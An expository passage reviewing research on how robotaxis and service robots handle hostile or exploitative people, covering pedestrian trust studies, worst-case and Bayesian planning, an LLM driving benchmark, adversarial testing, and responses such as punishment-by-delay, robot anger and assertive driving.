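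In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis on Public Roads*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this. They asked 33 people who lived near a crosswalk in a Chinese robotaxi zone to cross it as often as they could for 20 minutes. A Pony AI robotaxi drove back and forth in normal traffic, which included other robotaxis. Participants rated their trust in AVs before and after.

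The researchers report that trust rose. In their statistical model, the change over time was not significant on its own (p = 0.2), but trust afterwards was more closely tied to how safe people felt it was to cross in front of AVs. They measured that feeling only after the crossings, so the experience may have partly caused it. People who said they often made mistakes as pedestrians, or were less inclined to yield to vehicles, also trusted AVs more. The researchers think this is because the cars responded safely whenever these people took risks.

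That would be a good way to teach pedestrians to exploit the car, since the least careful ones would get the most proof that it stops. But the paper reports only trust, not whether people accepted smaller gaps by the end. The researchers may be able to find out from the drone recordings of everyone's movements.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), seventeen people completed two runs of a crossing experiment, and the gaps they accepted did not change significantly between runs. However, the nine participants who had ridden in the autonomous vehicle beforehand took more risks in front of it than the ten who hadn't. People may learn more about a car's abilities from riding in it than from crossing in front of it a few times. If so, regular robotaxi customers could become the pedestrians who take the most risks around these cars.

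Experience with AVs may not change everyone's attitude to them. In the virtual-reality study *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), people who crossed aggressively even when the AV signalled that it wouldn't yield were less likely to change their general attitude to AVs afterwards. These participants may already have been bold before the study.

None of these studies lasted long enough to show a habit forming. Hulse's observations covered five weeks and the Sydney recordings 14 months, but neither tracked individuals. Recent work on real encounters, such as *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026), examines how pedestrians adjust their movements to risk during a crossing, not how habits form. No published study appears to track the same pedestrians' behavior around robotaxis over weeks or months.

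### A study that would settle it

Researchers could recruit several hundred residents of a city where a robotaxi service is about to open and start observing them before the launch. Volunteers could carry a phone or tag that identifies them to cameras at a few busy crossings. For at least a year, the cameras would record every gap in traffic that a volunteer accepted or rejected, in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars.

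The human-driven cars are essential, because people may cross differently in summer or after a change in policing. To use invented numbers, suppose the average gap people accept in front of robotaxis falls from 5.0 to 4.2 seconds over six months, while the gap in front of human drivers falls from 5.0 to 4.8. The change specific to robotaxis is

(5.0 − 4.2) − (5.0 − 4.8) = 0.6 seconds

If that figure grew with the number of times a person had seen a robotaxi stop, learning would be the most likely explanation. If the gap fell equally for both types of car, people would be getting bolder in general, which would be more dangerous because human drivers are less certain to stop.

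The study would also have to record who had priority and whether the car had to brake hard, so that it didn't count lawful crossings as exploitation. The company would need to disclose the date of every software update that changed how its cars yield. An update that made the cars more assertive in some districts before others would be especially useful, because researchers could see whether pedestrians there started waiting again.

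## How a machine can model hostile people

A robotaxi's software has to respond to the person in front of it without knowing that person's motives, so its designers have to choose how to represent somebody who may want the vehicle to stop. They can treat the person as a moving obstacle, plan for the worst thing the person could do, calculate a risk from the circumstances, or try to infer what kind of person it is.

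### A moving obstacle

The simplest software forecasts a person's path, often as a straight line, and plans around it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues write in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) that this approach produced conservative robots that "always try to stay out of the way".

Forecasting a pedestrian's path from their current speed and direction needs little computing and works well for people who are on their way somewhere, but it works badly for someone who is in the road because the car is there. Suppose a man paces back and forth across a 3-metre lane at a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. Each time he turns round, the method predicts that he will leave the lane in about two seconds. The prediction is wrong every time, and the method keeps no record of its earlier errors.

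Newer planning software does allow for people changing their plans in response to the car. Sun and colleagues warn that such cars can become pushy, cutting people off or inching forward at junctions, so they add a penalty for inconveniencing others:

total cost = car's own cost + *λ* × max(0, *H* − *H*₀)

Here *H* is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and *H*₀ is that driver's cost in a comparison case, such as a road without the car. A larger *λ* makes the car more courteous.

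Under the penalty, a car gives a driver who is trying to barge in the same consideration as anyone else. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might make cars more courteous when they have no passengers. That would make an empty robotaxi the easiest car on the road to bully.

### The worst case

Some engineers make almost no assumptions about a person's motives. They work out everything the person could physically do, then look for a strategy that keeps the car safe in every case. Mathematically, this is a game in which the person is trying to cause a crash.

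Planning for the worst a person might do makes a car more cautious. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated an AV that had yet to determine whether somebody crossing the road was a pedestrian or a Segway rider. They let the pedestrian move at up to 2 metres per second and the rider at up to 8. To be safe for the next three seconds, the car has to allow for 6 metres of movement by a pedestrian or 24 metres by a rider, so it has to allow for 24 until it has determined which one it is facing.

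*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues that planning around every place a person could reach is unnecessarily conservative, because the car will see more as the person moves and can respond then. The exception is a car that loses its sensors just after making a plan.

A safe strategy may not exist if there is more than one adversary. In *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) studied an AV following a car whose driver might do anything within set limits of braking and acceleration. The AV had a safe strategy until they added an equally unpredictable car behind the AV. Then no starting position was safe, even though the AV could brake and accelerate harder than either car. If the car in front brakes while the one behind speeds up, the AV has no room to escape.

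Bahati and colleagues recovered some safe positions by assuming that the driver behind follows the car ahead normally and varies only in reaction time. They acknowledge that this model will sometimes misdescribe real drivers. It would certainly misdescribe a driver trying to hit the AV.

Engineers at Mobileye, which develops driving systems, reached a similar conclusion. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car with others on every side cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. The paper proposes a more modest standard called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which the car must never cause an accident and must be careful enough to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. But *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the mathematical proof of safety assumes that the other vehicles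 also act responsibly, and a hostile driver deliberately violates that assumption.

Worst-case planning has another weakness against harassment because it guards against collisions but not delay. A person standing motionless at the front bumper poses no danger to a stopped car, so the safest strategy is to stay stopped, which is what somebody blocking the car wants.

### A statistical risk

A third approach is to estimate how often things go wrong in similar circumstances, without considering what a particular person intends. The fullest example comes from the Osaka shopping mall where Brščić and colleagues studied children who pestered a robot.

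The researchers analysed 185 interactions between children and the robot, of which 19 (about 10%) were abusive. They fitted a logistic model, which turns a score *z* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

*z* = −3.084 + 0.5935*n* + 0.003218*t*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *n* is the number of other children present and *t* is how long the interaction has lasted, in seconds.

Take four children who have been with the robot for 30 seconds. Each of them has three others for company, so *n* is 3:

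*z* = −3.084 + 1.781 + 0.097 ≈ −1.207

*p* ≈ 0.23

The researchers give a value of 0.048 for a child alone with the robot at 30 seconds, and 0.084 when one other child is present.

In this model, one extra child raises the score as much as three extra minutes do. This is consistent with children egging one another on, but the model can't show that this is the cause, because children who go round the mall in groups may also be bolder. The coefficients are also imprecise because they are based on only 19 abusive interactions.

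The robot used the model to decide where to go. For each possible destination, its planning software ran 50 simulations of the next 60 seconds and used them to estimate the risk of abuse. The robot then headed for a place where the risk was low, which in practice meant moving toward the children's parents or into a crowd. The formula contains no term for parents or crowds, so the risk near them can come out lower only if children are likely to leave the robot alone sooner there.

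In the mall, 7 of 31 children (23%) abused the robot when it didn't use the planner, compared with 1 of 26 (4%) when it did. The paper's chi-squared test, uncorrected for small samples, gives a *p*-value just below .05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A two-sided Fisher test, which suits small counts better, gives about .06. If one more child had abused the robot when it used the planner, the chi-squared *p*-value would have been about .12.

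Both tests also assume that the children acted independently. The researchers' own model suggests they didn't, because abuse is much more likely in groups. Three friends kicking the robot together are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The planner probably helped, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

An advantage of this method is that the robot doesn't have to treat any individual as an offender. If it rolls toward a child's mother when three friends join the child, and the children were harmless, they lose only a few minutes with the robot. The larger drawback is that the robot can't do its job while it is retreating.

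The model also cannot recognise a determined individual. It rates a lone child as the lowest risk, but one man may have egged Waymo cars 30 times in Denver. A robotaxi company would need a new model built from its own incidents, with factors such as the time of night and crowd size.

Such a model could help a company decide where empty cars should wait between rides, or when to route them around an illegal street gathering. It would be less useful to a car already stuck in one, because a robotaxi can't get through a crowd to reach the parents of the people harassing it. A company that avoided every street with a high predicted risk could end up withdrawing service from whole neighbourhoods because of a few people who live or drink there.

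### A person of unknown type

The most ambitious approach is to infer intent. The software keeps a list of types of person, such as hostile and harmless, and gives each a probability. Whenever the person does something, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the behaviour is from a hostile person than from a harmless one.

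As an example with invented numbers, suppose 2% of the people who step in front of a car are hostile, so the odds that a given person is hostile are 2 to 98. The person then steps sideways to stay in front of the car as it steers around them. If hostile people are 16 times more likely to do this than others, the odds rise to 32 to 98, a probability of about 25%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 512 to 98, or about 84%.

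The first result is low, even though the sign is strong, because harmless people far outnumber hostile ones. Of 10,000 people, 200 are hostile and 9,800 are not. If 80% of the hostile people and 5% of the others show the sign, that makes 160 hostile people and 490 harmless ones. About three-quarters of the people who show the sign are therefore harmless.

Inference can make a car drive much less cautiously. Hu and colleagues compared four ways of planning around a pedestrian or Segway rider, running 1,000 simulated trials of each. They counted a collision or leaving the road as a failure.

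| How the car planned | Failures | Average time | Failures when the person broke the model's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Ignored types that currently seemed unlikely | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Guarded against every type throughout | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Allowed for what it would learn on the way | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

The last planner was almost as fast as the reckless one and, in the main test, as safe as the most cautious one. A person's early movements usually give some warning of what they will do next, so this planner lets the car put off some of its caution until that warning appears. Its safety guarantee assumes that nobody acts like a Segway rider while the software still assigns a very low probability to their being one. When the simulated person could break that assumption, the car failed in 3.3% of trials. Guarding against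 everything remained perfectly safe but always took about a third longer.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports a harder version, in which the car also had to work out which of nine places the person was heading for. Software trained to make the car fail controlled the person's movements. A car that planned for the worst case without inference stayed safe in 77.7% of trials and finished 37.6% of them within 10 seconds. With inference, the figures were 94.3% and 99.8%.

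Surprisingly, the worst-case planner was less safe as well as slower. This is probably because this version of the problem was too complicated to solve exactly, so both planners used neural networks to approximate the answer, and an approximate worst-case plan loses the guarantee that makes it attractive. The results also come from a single simulated scene with one opponent.

Most of the remaining danger came from wrong guesses about the person. In a separate set of 20,000 simulations, the inference failed in 475 runs, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of the runs in which it succeeded. Hu therefore trained a second program to predict when the inference would be unreliable, so that the car could switch to a more cautious backup or hand control to a human driver. A robotaxi with no driver could use only the backup.

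A similar idea can stop an AV from yielding too readily at a junction. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*, Li, Hua and Sun (2024) simulated a driver who turned left across an AV's path at 10% over the speed limit and refused to yield. With only a basic game model, the AV slowed almost to a standstill. When it also adjusted the weight it gave to safety and estimated the probability that the driver was malicious, its speed never dropped below about 2.5 metres per second.

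Li and colleagues assume that the vehicles share their positions and speeds electronically and that each vehicle's payoffs are available to the others, but a malicious driver would have little reason to share this information. They also equate malice with speeding or not yielding, though a driver who does either may just be late. The driver's motive hardly matters for avoiding a crash, but it would matter a great deal if the car then treated the driver as an enemy.

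### How long the software takes to change its mind

A person's type can change during an encounter. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) simulates a driver who behaves normally for three seconds and then turns aggressive, closing the gap the AV was about to merge into. The AV could adapt because it kept replanning from its latest observations.

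*Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) applies the same principle to pedestrians. Its software keeps updating its estimates of how rational a pedestrian is and how many steps ahead they are thinking, because fixed estimates would not reflect a change of mind.

The danger lies in the time a robot takes to correct a wrong initial idea about a person. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) gives engineers a way to calculate that delay. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) uses the worst-case delay to set how long a car guards against every possible intent before committing to one plan. If the car commits too early, it may end up where it has no safe response to what the person does next.

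In the Bayes example, software that had estimated a 0.1% chance that a person was hostile would need three signs of the same strength to raise that estimate to 80%. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum for the estimate, say 1%, but the car will then remain somewhat cautious around everyone.

### People who can't get out of the way

Most research on inference sorts people into types such as pedestrian and Segway rider, or aggressive and normal driver. The types that matter most for harassment are harder to tell apart. To a car, a person refusing to move looks much like a deaf person who doesn't react to the horn, someone with dementia who doesn't know why they are standing in the road, a wheelchair user who is stuck, or a frightened child who has frozen.

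*SUMMIT* (2019), a simulator of crowded city traffic, offers a starting point by letting the software classify each road user as attentive, meaning they help to avoid a collision, or distracted, meaning they don't interact with the car. The distracted category allows for people who are unresponsive without being hostile.

Leaving such people out of the list of types has serious consequences. Suppose 95% of people who stop in front of a car are ordinary, 2% are hostile and 3% can't respond. After a polite beep, 5% of the ordinary people stay put, compared with 80% of each of the other two groups.

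| | Before any beep | After one ignored beep | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 54% | 7% |
| Hostile | 2% | 18% | 37% |
| Unable to respond | 3% | 27% | 56% |

With only two types of person in the model, the software would have assigned an 84% probability to hostility after two ignored beeps. With three types, the person is more likely to need help than to be hostile. Further ignored beeps don't change that comparison, and the probability of hostility never rises above 40%. Whatever stopped the person responding to the first beep also stopped them responding to the second, so the second ignored beep is not independent evidence.

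How sure the software should be depends on what the car will do next. If treating a harmless person as hostile is *k* times as bad as treating a hostile person as harmless, the car should act on its suspicion only when the probability of hostility is above

*k* / (*k* + 1)

If the car only asks a remote worker to look at its cameras, a mistake wastes a minute of the worker's time. With *k* at 0.1, a 9% suspicion is enough. If the car edges toward the person to make them uncomfortable, a mistake could injure someone who can't move. With *k* at 100, the software must be 99% sure, a level it never reaches in the example above.

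Such errors would affect some people more than others. A person who walks with difficulty might trigger the software at every crossing, every day, while most people never triggered it. A wheelchair user in Sydney unknowingly held up a research car for two and a half minutes, and such software would have flagged that person as possibly hostile.

### Looking harmless on purpose

Anyone who knows that a car makes allowances for confused people can pretend to be confused. An attacker could limp, stare at a phone, or drop a bag in the road and slowly pick up its contents.

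In the two-type example, a suspicious act raises the probability of hostility from 2% to 25%. If the attacker then does something that a harmless person is 16 times more likely to do than a hostile one, the probability falls back to 2%. By alternating the two, the attacker can block the car indefinitely without the probability rising above 25%.

Hu's simulated adversary learned on its own to move in ways that kept the car's estimate of its type near fifty-fifty, so the software couldn't classify it in time. Real pranksters can't see the software's probabilities or practise against it thousands of times. But they can watch what the car does, and a video of a trick that works once can reach millions of people.

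Designers can reduce the value of pretending by basing some responses on how long the car has been stuck rather than why. A car that calls a remote worker after, say, 60 seconds gets the same help whether the person in front of it is faking illness or having a stroke. The worker can ask what is wrong and send an ambulance or the police. Someone faking illness could still delay each car by a minute, but would gain nothing by pretending. Any response meant to punish repeat offenders would need much better evidence of intent.

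### Can language models spot a feint?

Some researchers hope that large language models, trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour, will be better at inferring people's intent than hand-built lists of types. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests this with a benchmark in which a model drives a simulated car. At each step, the model receives a written description of the scene, with positions, speeds and recent movements, and replies with an action such as proceeding, yielding or stopping. The run ends when the car gets through, crashes or runs out of time.

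In all three scenarios, the car cannot see the other person's intent. In the first, a driver at a junction will either give way or drive through. In the second, a driver on a main road may or may not make room for the car to merge. In the third, a pedestrian lurches toward the road and then either crosses or stops short. No fixed policy works in all cases, because a car that always stops would make no progress and one that always goes would hit the pedestrians who cross.

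Kumar ran six models through 200 episodes of each scenario. The table shows the share of episodes each model completed successfully, alongside the results for a simple hand-written program and a car that always proceeds.

| | Junction | Pedestrian feint | Merge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
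| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always proceeds | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When pedestrians feinted, the weakest models failed mostly by stalling. DeepSeek ran out of time in 65% of episodes. In one recorded run, it braked for a pedestrian who was only feinting, then kept inching forward without ever getting past. This is another example of the freezing robot problem, and it means a person could deliberately hold up such a car with a single convincing feint.

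The success rates can mislead because they count stalls and collisions equally as failures. The car that always proceeds beat four of the six models on the feints, but it hit somebody in 39% of episodes. On a real street, DeepSeek's excessive caution would be a much less serious fault than hitting people.

A model can also work out what somebody intends but fail to act on it successfully. At the junction, Mistral's model chose the right manoeuvre for the other driver's intent 92% of the time but got through in only 58% of episodes.

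In a harder version of the junction, a driver who means to go through first bluffs by braking gently, as if giving way, then speeds up when the car starts to go. Qwen's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.40 and DeepSeek's from 0.90 to 0.60, while Gemini's stayed close to 1.00. Kumar suggests that Gemini waited until the other driver was committed instead of reacting to the first movement. The hand-written program wins in a similar way, by creeping forward, watching, and going only when the other party's behaviour has made clear who will go first.

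The six models were small or already dated by late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. The benchmark also gives each model a perfect written description of the scene, whereas a real car has to interpret the scene from sensor data. The benchmark's pedestrians are easier to handle than a determined prankster because each one either crosses or stops short, so a model can always succeed with patience and good timing. Kumar has not yet built a pedestrian who pauses and then darts out, and no scenario includes one who stays put.

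### Testing a car against hostile people

To test its cars against hostile people, a company needs a list of what such people do. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) sorts everything that can cause trouble for an AV into 15 classes, from worn-out parts to flying objects. Developers can combine the classes into test scenes, such as a pedestrian, poor light and a wet road. Combinations seem to be normal, since 101 of the 116 California collisions used to check the taxonomy involved more than one possible cause.

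The taxonomy covered the main cause of all but two of those collisions (98.3%). Other vehicles were the main cause in 72, and vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, in 10. In both unclassified collisions, someone had opened the door of a parked car in the AV's path.

The classification by Saffary and colleagues is much less helpful for testing against harassment. It mentions that pedestrians and cyclists may obstruct the road maliciously, but none of its classes depends on intent. A driver who brakes suddenly to provoke a robotaxi and one who brakes for a cat both count as "traffic agents". Pedestrians are grouped with weather and animals under the natural environment because they are unpredictable. Saffary and colleagues leave an attacker's degree of control over events to future work. The collision reports they relied on, like the federal crash data, omit blockades without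 contact.

Software can search for hostile tactics that nobody thought to list. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (Qin and Best, 2019) describes simulated pedestrians and drivers that learn by trial and error how to make an AV break its safety rules. The trained agents also worked against cars they hadn't encountered in training. The paper limits them to "reasonable adversarial behavior" because no car could avoid a pedestrian who suddenly jumps under its wheels, so testers would learn nothing about its software from the crash.

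Those agents are rewarded for causing failures. To model harassment, they should also be rewarded for every second they delay the car, because an attacker can ruin a trip without causing a crash.

Every test with a hostile person also needs a matching test with a harmless one. For example, a man might ignore the horn in one run because he wants to block the car, and in the other because he is deaf. If his movements are identical for the first 20 seconds, the car should behave the same way in both runs during that time. If it doesn't, it is reacting to something other than his behaviour, such as his clothes or the way he stands.

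A test that includes too many hostile people can also make software seem more reliable than it would be on a real street. If software flags 80% of hostile people and 5% of harmless ones, 94% of the people it flags will be hostile in a simulation where half of the people are hostile. On a street where 2% are hostile, only about a quarter of the people it flags will be.

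## Whether the machine should push back

A robotaxi that correctly identifies a hostile person still needs a way to respond. If it only waits, somebody who wanted to block it has succeeded. Researchers and companies have considered four other responses: punishing the offender, protesting, driving more assertively, and hiding the fact that the car drives itself. Each might work on some people, but there is little evidence for any of them.

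### Making a bully wait

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested punishment in an online driving game. They began with the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory that players who meet repeatedly can keep each other cooperating by threatening to punish bad behaviour in later rounds. But some punishments, such as crashing on purpose, are dangerous, and others also hurt the punisher, as when a car blocks a rude driver forever and so never reaches its own destination.

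The researchers therefore looked for the cheapest punishment that would still hurt enough. They named it after the Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The car chooses the strategy π that makes

*V*car(π, *M*(π)) as large as possible, provided that *V*human(π, *M*(π)) ≤ *θ*

Here *M*(π) is the human's best reply to the car's strategy, and the two *V*s are the average scores the car and the human then get. The cap, *θ*, is the most the human can score while the car is punishing them, so a lower cap means a harsher punishment.

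In the game, a player's car and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever started closer had the right of way. The researchers recruited American players online and paid them 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to get across. Each person played 20 rounds.

In the simplified game the researchers used for their calculations, a human earned about 12 cents for crossing first and about 10 for crossing second. With no cap on the human's earnings, the car's best strategy was to take the bridge first every time, even when the human had priority, so the car would have been bullying the human. To push the human's earnings below 10 cents, the car had to take the bridge and then delay the human further. The researchers set the cap at 2 cents, so the car blocked the human for 18 seconds.

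The car followed the right-of-way rules until a player bullied it, either by forcing it to reverse off the bridge when it had priority or by keeping it from finishing within the 26-second limit. It then punished the player in the next round and went back to normal if the player behaved. A control group faced a submissive car that always backed off.

The researchers excluded the players who never bullied the car, about 15% of the total, because the punishment never began for them. Of the rest, 14 of the 31 who faced the punishing car stopped after one offence, compared with none of the 16 who faced the submissive one (p = 0.0016). The other 17 bullied the punishing car again, though most players in that group stopped within a few rounds.

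The control group also provides some of the clearest evidence for the exploitation view. Once these players learned the car would reverse, they tended to take advantage of it at every opportunity. Only 32% described their own driving as fair, while 91% said the car's was. They knew they were behaving badly but continued because it benefited them and nobody got hurt.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the blocking from the effect of the horn, because the car honked both while a player was bullying it and throughout the punishment round. Players commented mostly on the money they had lost, which suggests that the blocking mattered more. But Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the honking, players didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. A driver held up by a silent robotaxi on a real street might assume that it had broken down.

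The payoffs were also artificial, because players earned money only for speed and had no passengers, police or risk of injury to consider. The game therefore rewarded bullying more directly than most real journeys do.

### Punishment on a real road

In the simplified game, going first gained a player about 2 cents, and a punishment cost about 8 compared with simply going second. If *q* is the chance that an offence leads to punishment, bullying stops paying when

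8*q* > 2

or when *q* is above 25%. In the experiment *q* was 100%, since the same car met the same player again seconds later. A driver who cuts off a robotaxi in Los Angeles may never see that car again.

A company could get round this by having its cars share their records. Anybody who drives regularly in a city with a thousand robotaxis will soon meet another one, which could punish what the first one recorded. But the fleet would have to recognise the offender. For drivers, that means keeping a list of number plates, which identify the car rather than the driver, so the fleet might punish an offender's spouse. For pedestrians, it would probably mean recognising faces. Some people already object to robotaxis because they film the street, and they would have a much stronger case against a fleet that stored people's faces in order to retaliate later.

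The formula also includes only two players. If four cars are queuing behind the offender, an 18-second block delays the offender by 18 seconds and the people behind by a combined 72 seconds at least. The robotaxi's paying passenger waits too. San Francisco officials already complain about AVs that block traffic by accident, and they are unlikely to accept ones that do it deliberately.

Punishment by delay can deter only people who care about the delay. A pedestrian who steps out to see what the car will do gets a more interesting reaction if it honks and stays stopped. A protester who wants the public to see robotaxis as a nuisance could provoke one into blocking a bus lane and then film it.

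Calculating the punishment is also harder in real traffic, where road users move simultaneously and their actions can have random results. Cooper and colleagues could calculate it efficiently because their players took turns and nothing happened by chance. They note that the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, once players can move simultaneously or chance is involved.

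General Motors has patented a less punitive system, described in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026). It assesses the risk from a hostile pedestrian or cyclist and escalates from lights and sounds to driving a different way, or even notifying the authorities. This leaves punishment to people who can hear the offender's side. However, the patent doesn't show that any car uses the system, and the police would soon lose patience if cars called them about every pedestrian who stepped into the road twice.

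### Robots that get angry

A robot can object to abuse without delaying anybody. Polite requests and appeals to pity have not worked well, so Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda tried having a robot express anger in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024). Brščić and Kanda had earlier worked on the mall robot that escaped from children, and they wanted a method that would let a robot stay and do its job.

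Researchers showed ten members of their laboratory videos of children abusing a robot and asked how they would react in the robot's place. The answers suggested three kinds of anger, which the researchers programmed into a wheeled robot with arms. In an online survey, 112 adults watched videos of this robot and recognised all three as anger.

The main experiment involved 23 Japanese children aged seven to nine. Each child did arithmetic for six minutes, then took a six-minute break in a room that the robot patrolled. They did this four times. The robot displayed a different mood each time and wore a new hat and name tag to suggest that it was a different robot. A student working with the researchers showed the child how to block it, encouraged the child to try, and then sat in a corner.

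The robot had an anger score from 0 to 100, which rose by 2 points a second while somebody blocked it and fell by half a point a second when the way was clear. Mild anger began at 65 and strong anger at 95. Starting from 0, the score reached these thresholds after about 33 and 48 seconds of obstruction.

| Robot's manner | What it did | Children who called it scary | Number of obstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
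| Calm | Repeated its request to move | 0 | 4.65 on average |
| Furious | Spoke loudly, fast and at a high pitch, spun on the spot, swung its arm | 9 | 2.91 on average, a significant drop |
| Quiet anger | Looked down, spoke in a lower voice, moved its arm as if clenching a fist | 5 | No significant change |
| Scolding | Pointed and lectured in difficult, adult language | 7 | No significant change |

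Children blocked the robot 37% less often when it acted furious than when it acted calm, but the total time they spent blocking it did not fall significantly. Time matters most to a company that uses robots for deliveries. The result for time was unclear partly because some children ignored the anger and blocked the robot for long periods however it acted.

Thirteen of the children said they were curious about the robot's behaviour or found it amusing. One thought the robot was scary but wanted to hear what it would say next. Another lay down in front of it and pretended to sleep. Children like these find an angry robot more entertaining than a calm one.

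Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that fury worked, when the other kinds of anger didn't, because it frightened the children, though they didn't measure fear directly. If they are right, the effect may not last. One child said, "Robots do not hit, but a person might," and a child who meets the same furious robot every week will probably learn that nothing follows the shouting.

The setting was also unusual. An adult had invited the children to block the robot, so they may have felt less guilty about it than a child in a shopping centre would. Each child was alone, whereas abuse in the mall was much more likely when other children were present. A group of friends might well dare one another to make the robot react.

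The researchers say they are unsure whether robots should show anger at all, and ask who would be responsible if an angry robot frightened a child too much. In favour of anger, they suggest that letting children abuse robots at school might encourage the children to bully one another, and note that everybody accepts anger from a dog that keeps getting poked. If a company uses anger, they want the robot to try polite requests first, then show anger gradually, and only to people who persist. That seems a sensible minimum, but it doesn't help a child who is blocking the robot because they don't understand what they're supposed to do.

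### Pleas that people laugh at

Anger at least reduced one measure of obstruction. Pleading seems to do less, and it can backfire. In the campus experiment reported in *Too good to be true*, a small robot offered people free gifts and told those who handled it not to touch it. Two of them left, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until staff stepped in.

Other research is consistent with this. Strait and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people were generally unmoved by a robot's pleas for sympathy. Nishiwaki and colleagues mention an older project in which boys were aggressive towards a social robot. The robot's angry expressions calmed the boys somewhat, while its other emotional expressions tended to make matters worse, but this was an anecdote, not a measured result.

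The curiosity view explains quite well why talking back can invite more harassment. Someone who pokes a robot to see what happens gets a reaction when it talks, so they poke it again. By that reasoning, a machine facing curious people should react as little as it can, and a robotaxi that just stays still has an advantage. But staying still doesn't discourage someone who wants to keep the car where it is.

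Withdrawing may not prevent abuse either, as the insult to the talking robot in the church showed. Blair and colleagues had agreed with the people running the building that the robot should end off-topic conversations. They found the insult particularly unexpected in a place where visitors usually show respect.

### When onlookers take the robot's side

A robot's plea that fails to stop the offender may still prompt a bystander to intervene. Nishiwaki and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which emotional reactions from a mistreated robot, or from other robots nearby, led people to step in. These studies used small robots and only two people at a time, so they don't show what a crowd would do.

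The robot's appearance seems to affect how much onlookers care. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of someone abusing a robot. The robot looked like a mechanical spider in one video, walked on two legs in another, and was a Unitree humanoid in the third. Viewers' average anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. They also reported more guilt about the two-legged robot than about the spider.

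Viewers tended to discuss the spider as property. One said that robots already have protection: "It's called 'property law'." With the two-legged robot, they talked about bullying and the character of the person kicking it. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a follow-up that used the same videos, concludes that a robot's human-likeness affects whether people care about its treatment, and that their moral outlook affects how they reason about it.

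The abuse differed from video to video, which weakens the comparison. Somebody tore the spider's legs off one by one, kicked the two-legged robot over, and shoved and taunted the humanoid. Viewers may have been reacting partly to the taunts. The paper also describes the third robot as humanoid in one place and as four-legged and animal-like in another, so it is hard to tell which features mattered.

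The main limitation of Yang and colleagues' study is that it measured feelings, and a viewer who gets angry at home may still walk past harassment on the street. *Playing the robot's advocate* (2025) looks at what bystanders say. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a dancing robot to stop. One onlooker objects that it hasn't finished its dance, and another tells the man he is disturbing it. The robot then announces that it can't stop because it isn't dancing, and everybody laughs. People will evidently speak up for a robot in public, at least when they are half joking and risk nothing by it.

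These findings are more useful to delivery companies than to robotaxi companies. The passer-by in Philadelphia who shooed schoolchildren away from a delivery robot did what its operator would hope for. A friendly face might make such help more common, but it might also attract more children. A robotaxi looks like a car, so onlookers are unlikely to feel guilty when someone harasses it, though they may well help if they can see a frightened passenger inside.

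### Driving more assertively

Waymo has instead changed how its cars drive in ordinary traffic, so they hesitate less and give people fewer chances to take advantage. In 2016, Dietmar Exler of Mercedes-Benz doubted that regulators would let companies make AVs more aggressive, but by late 2025 Waymo was openly discussing doing so.

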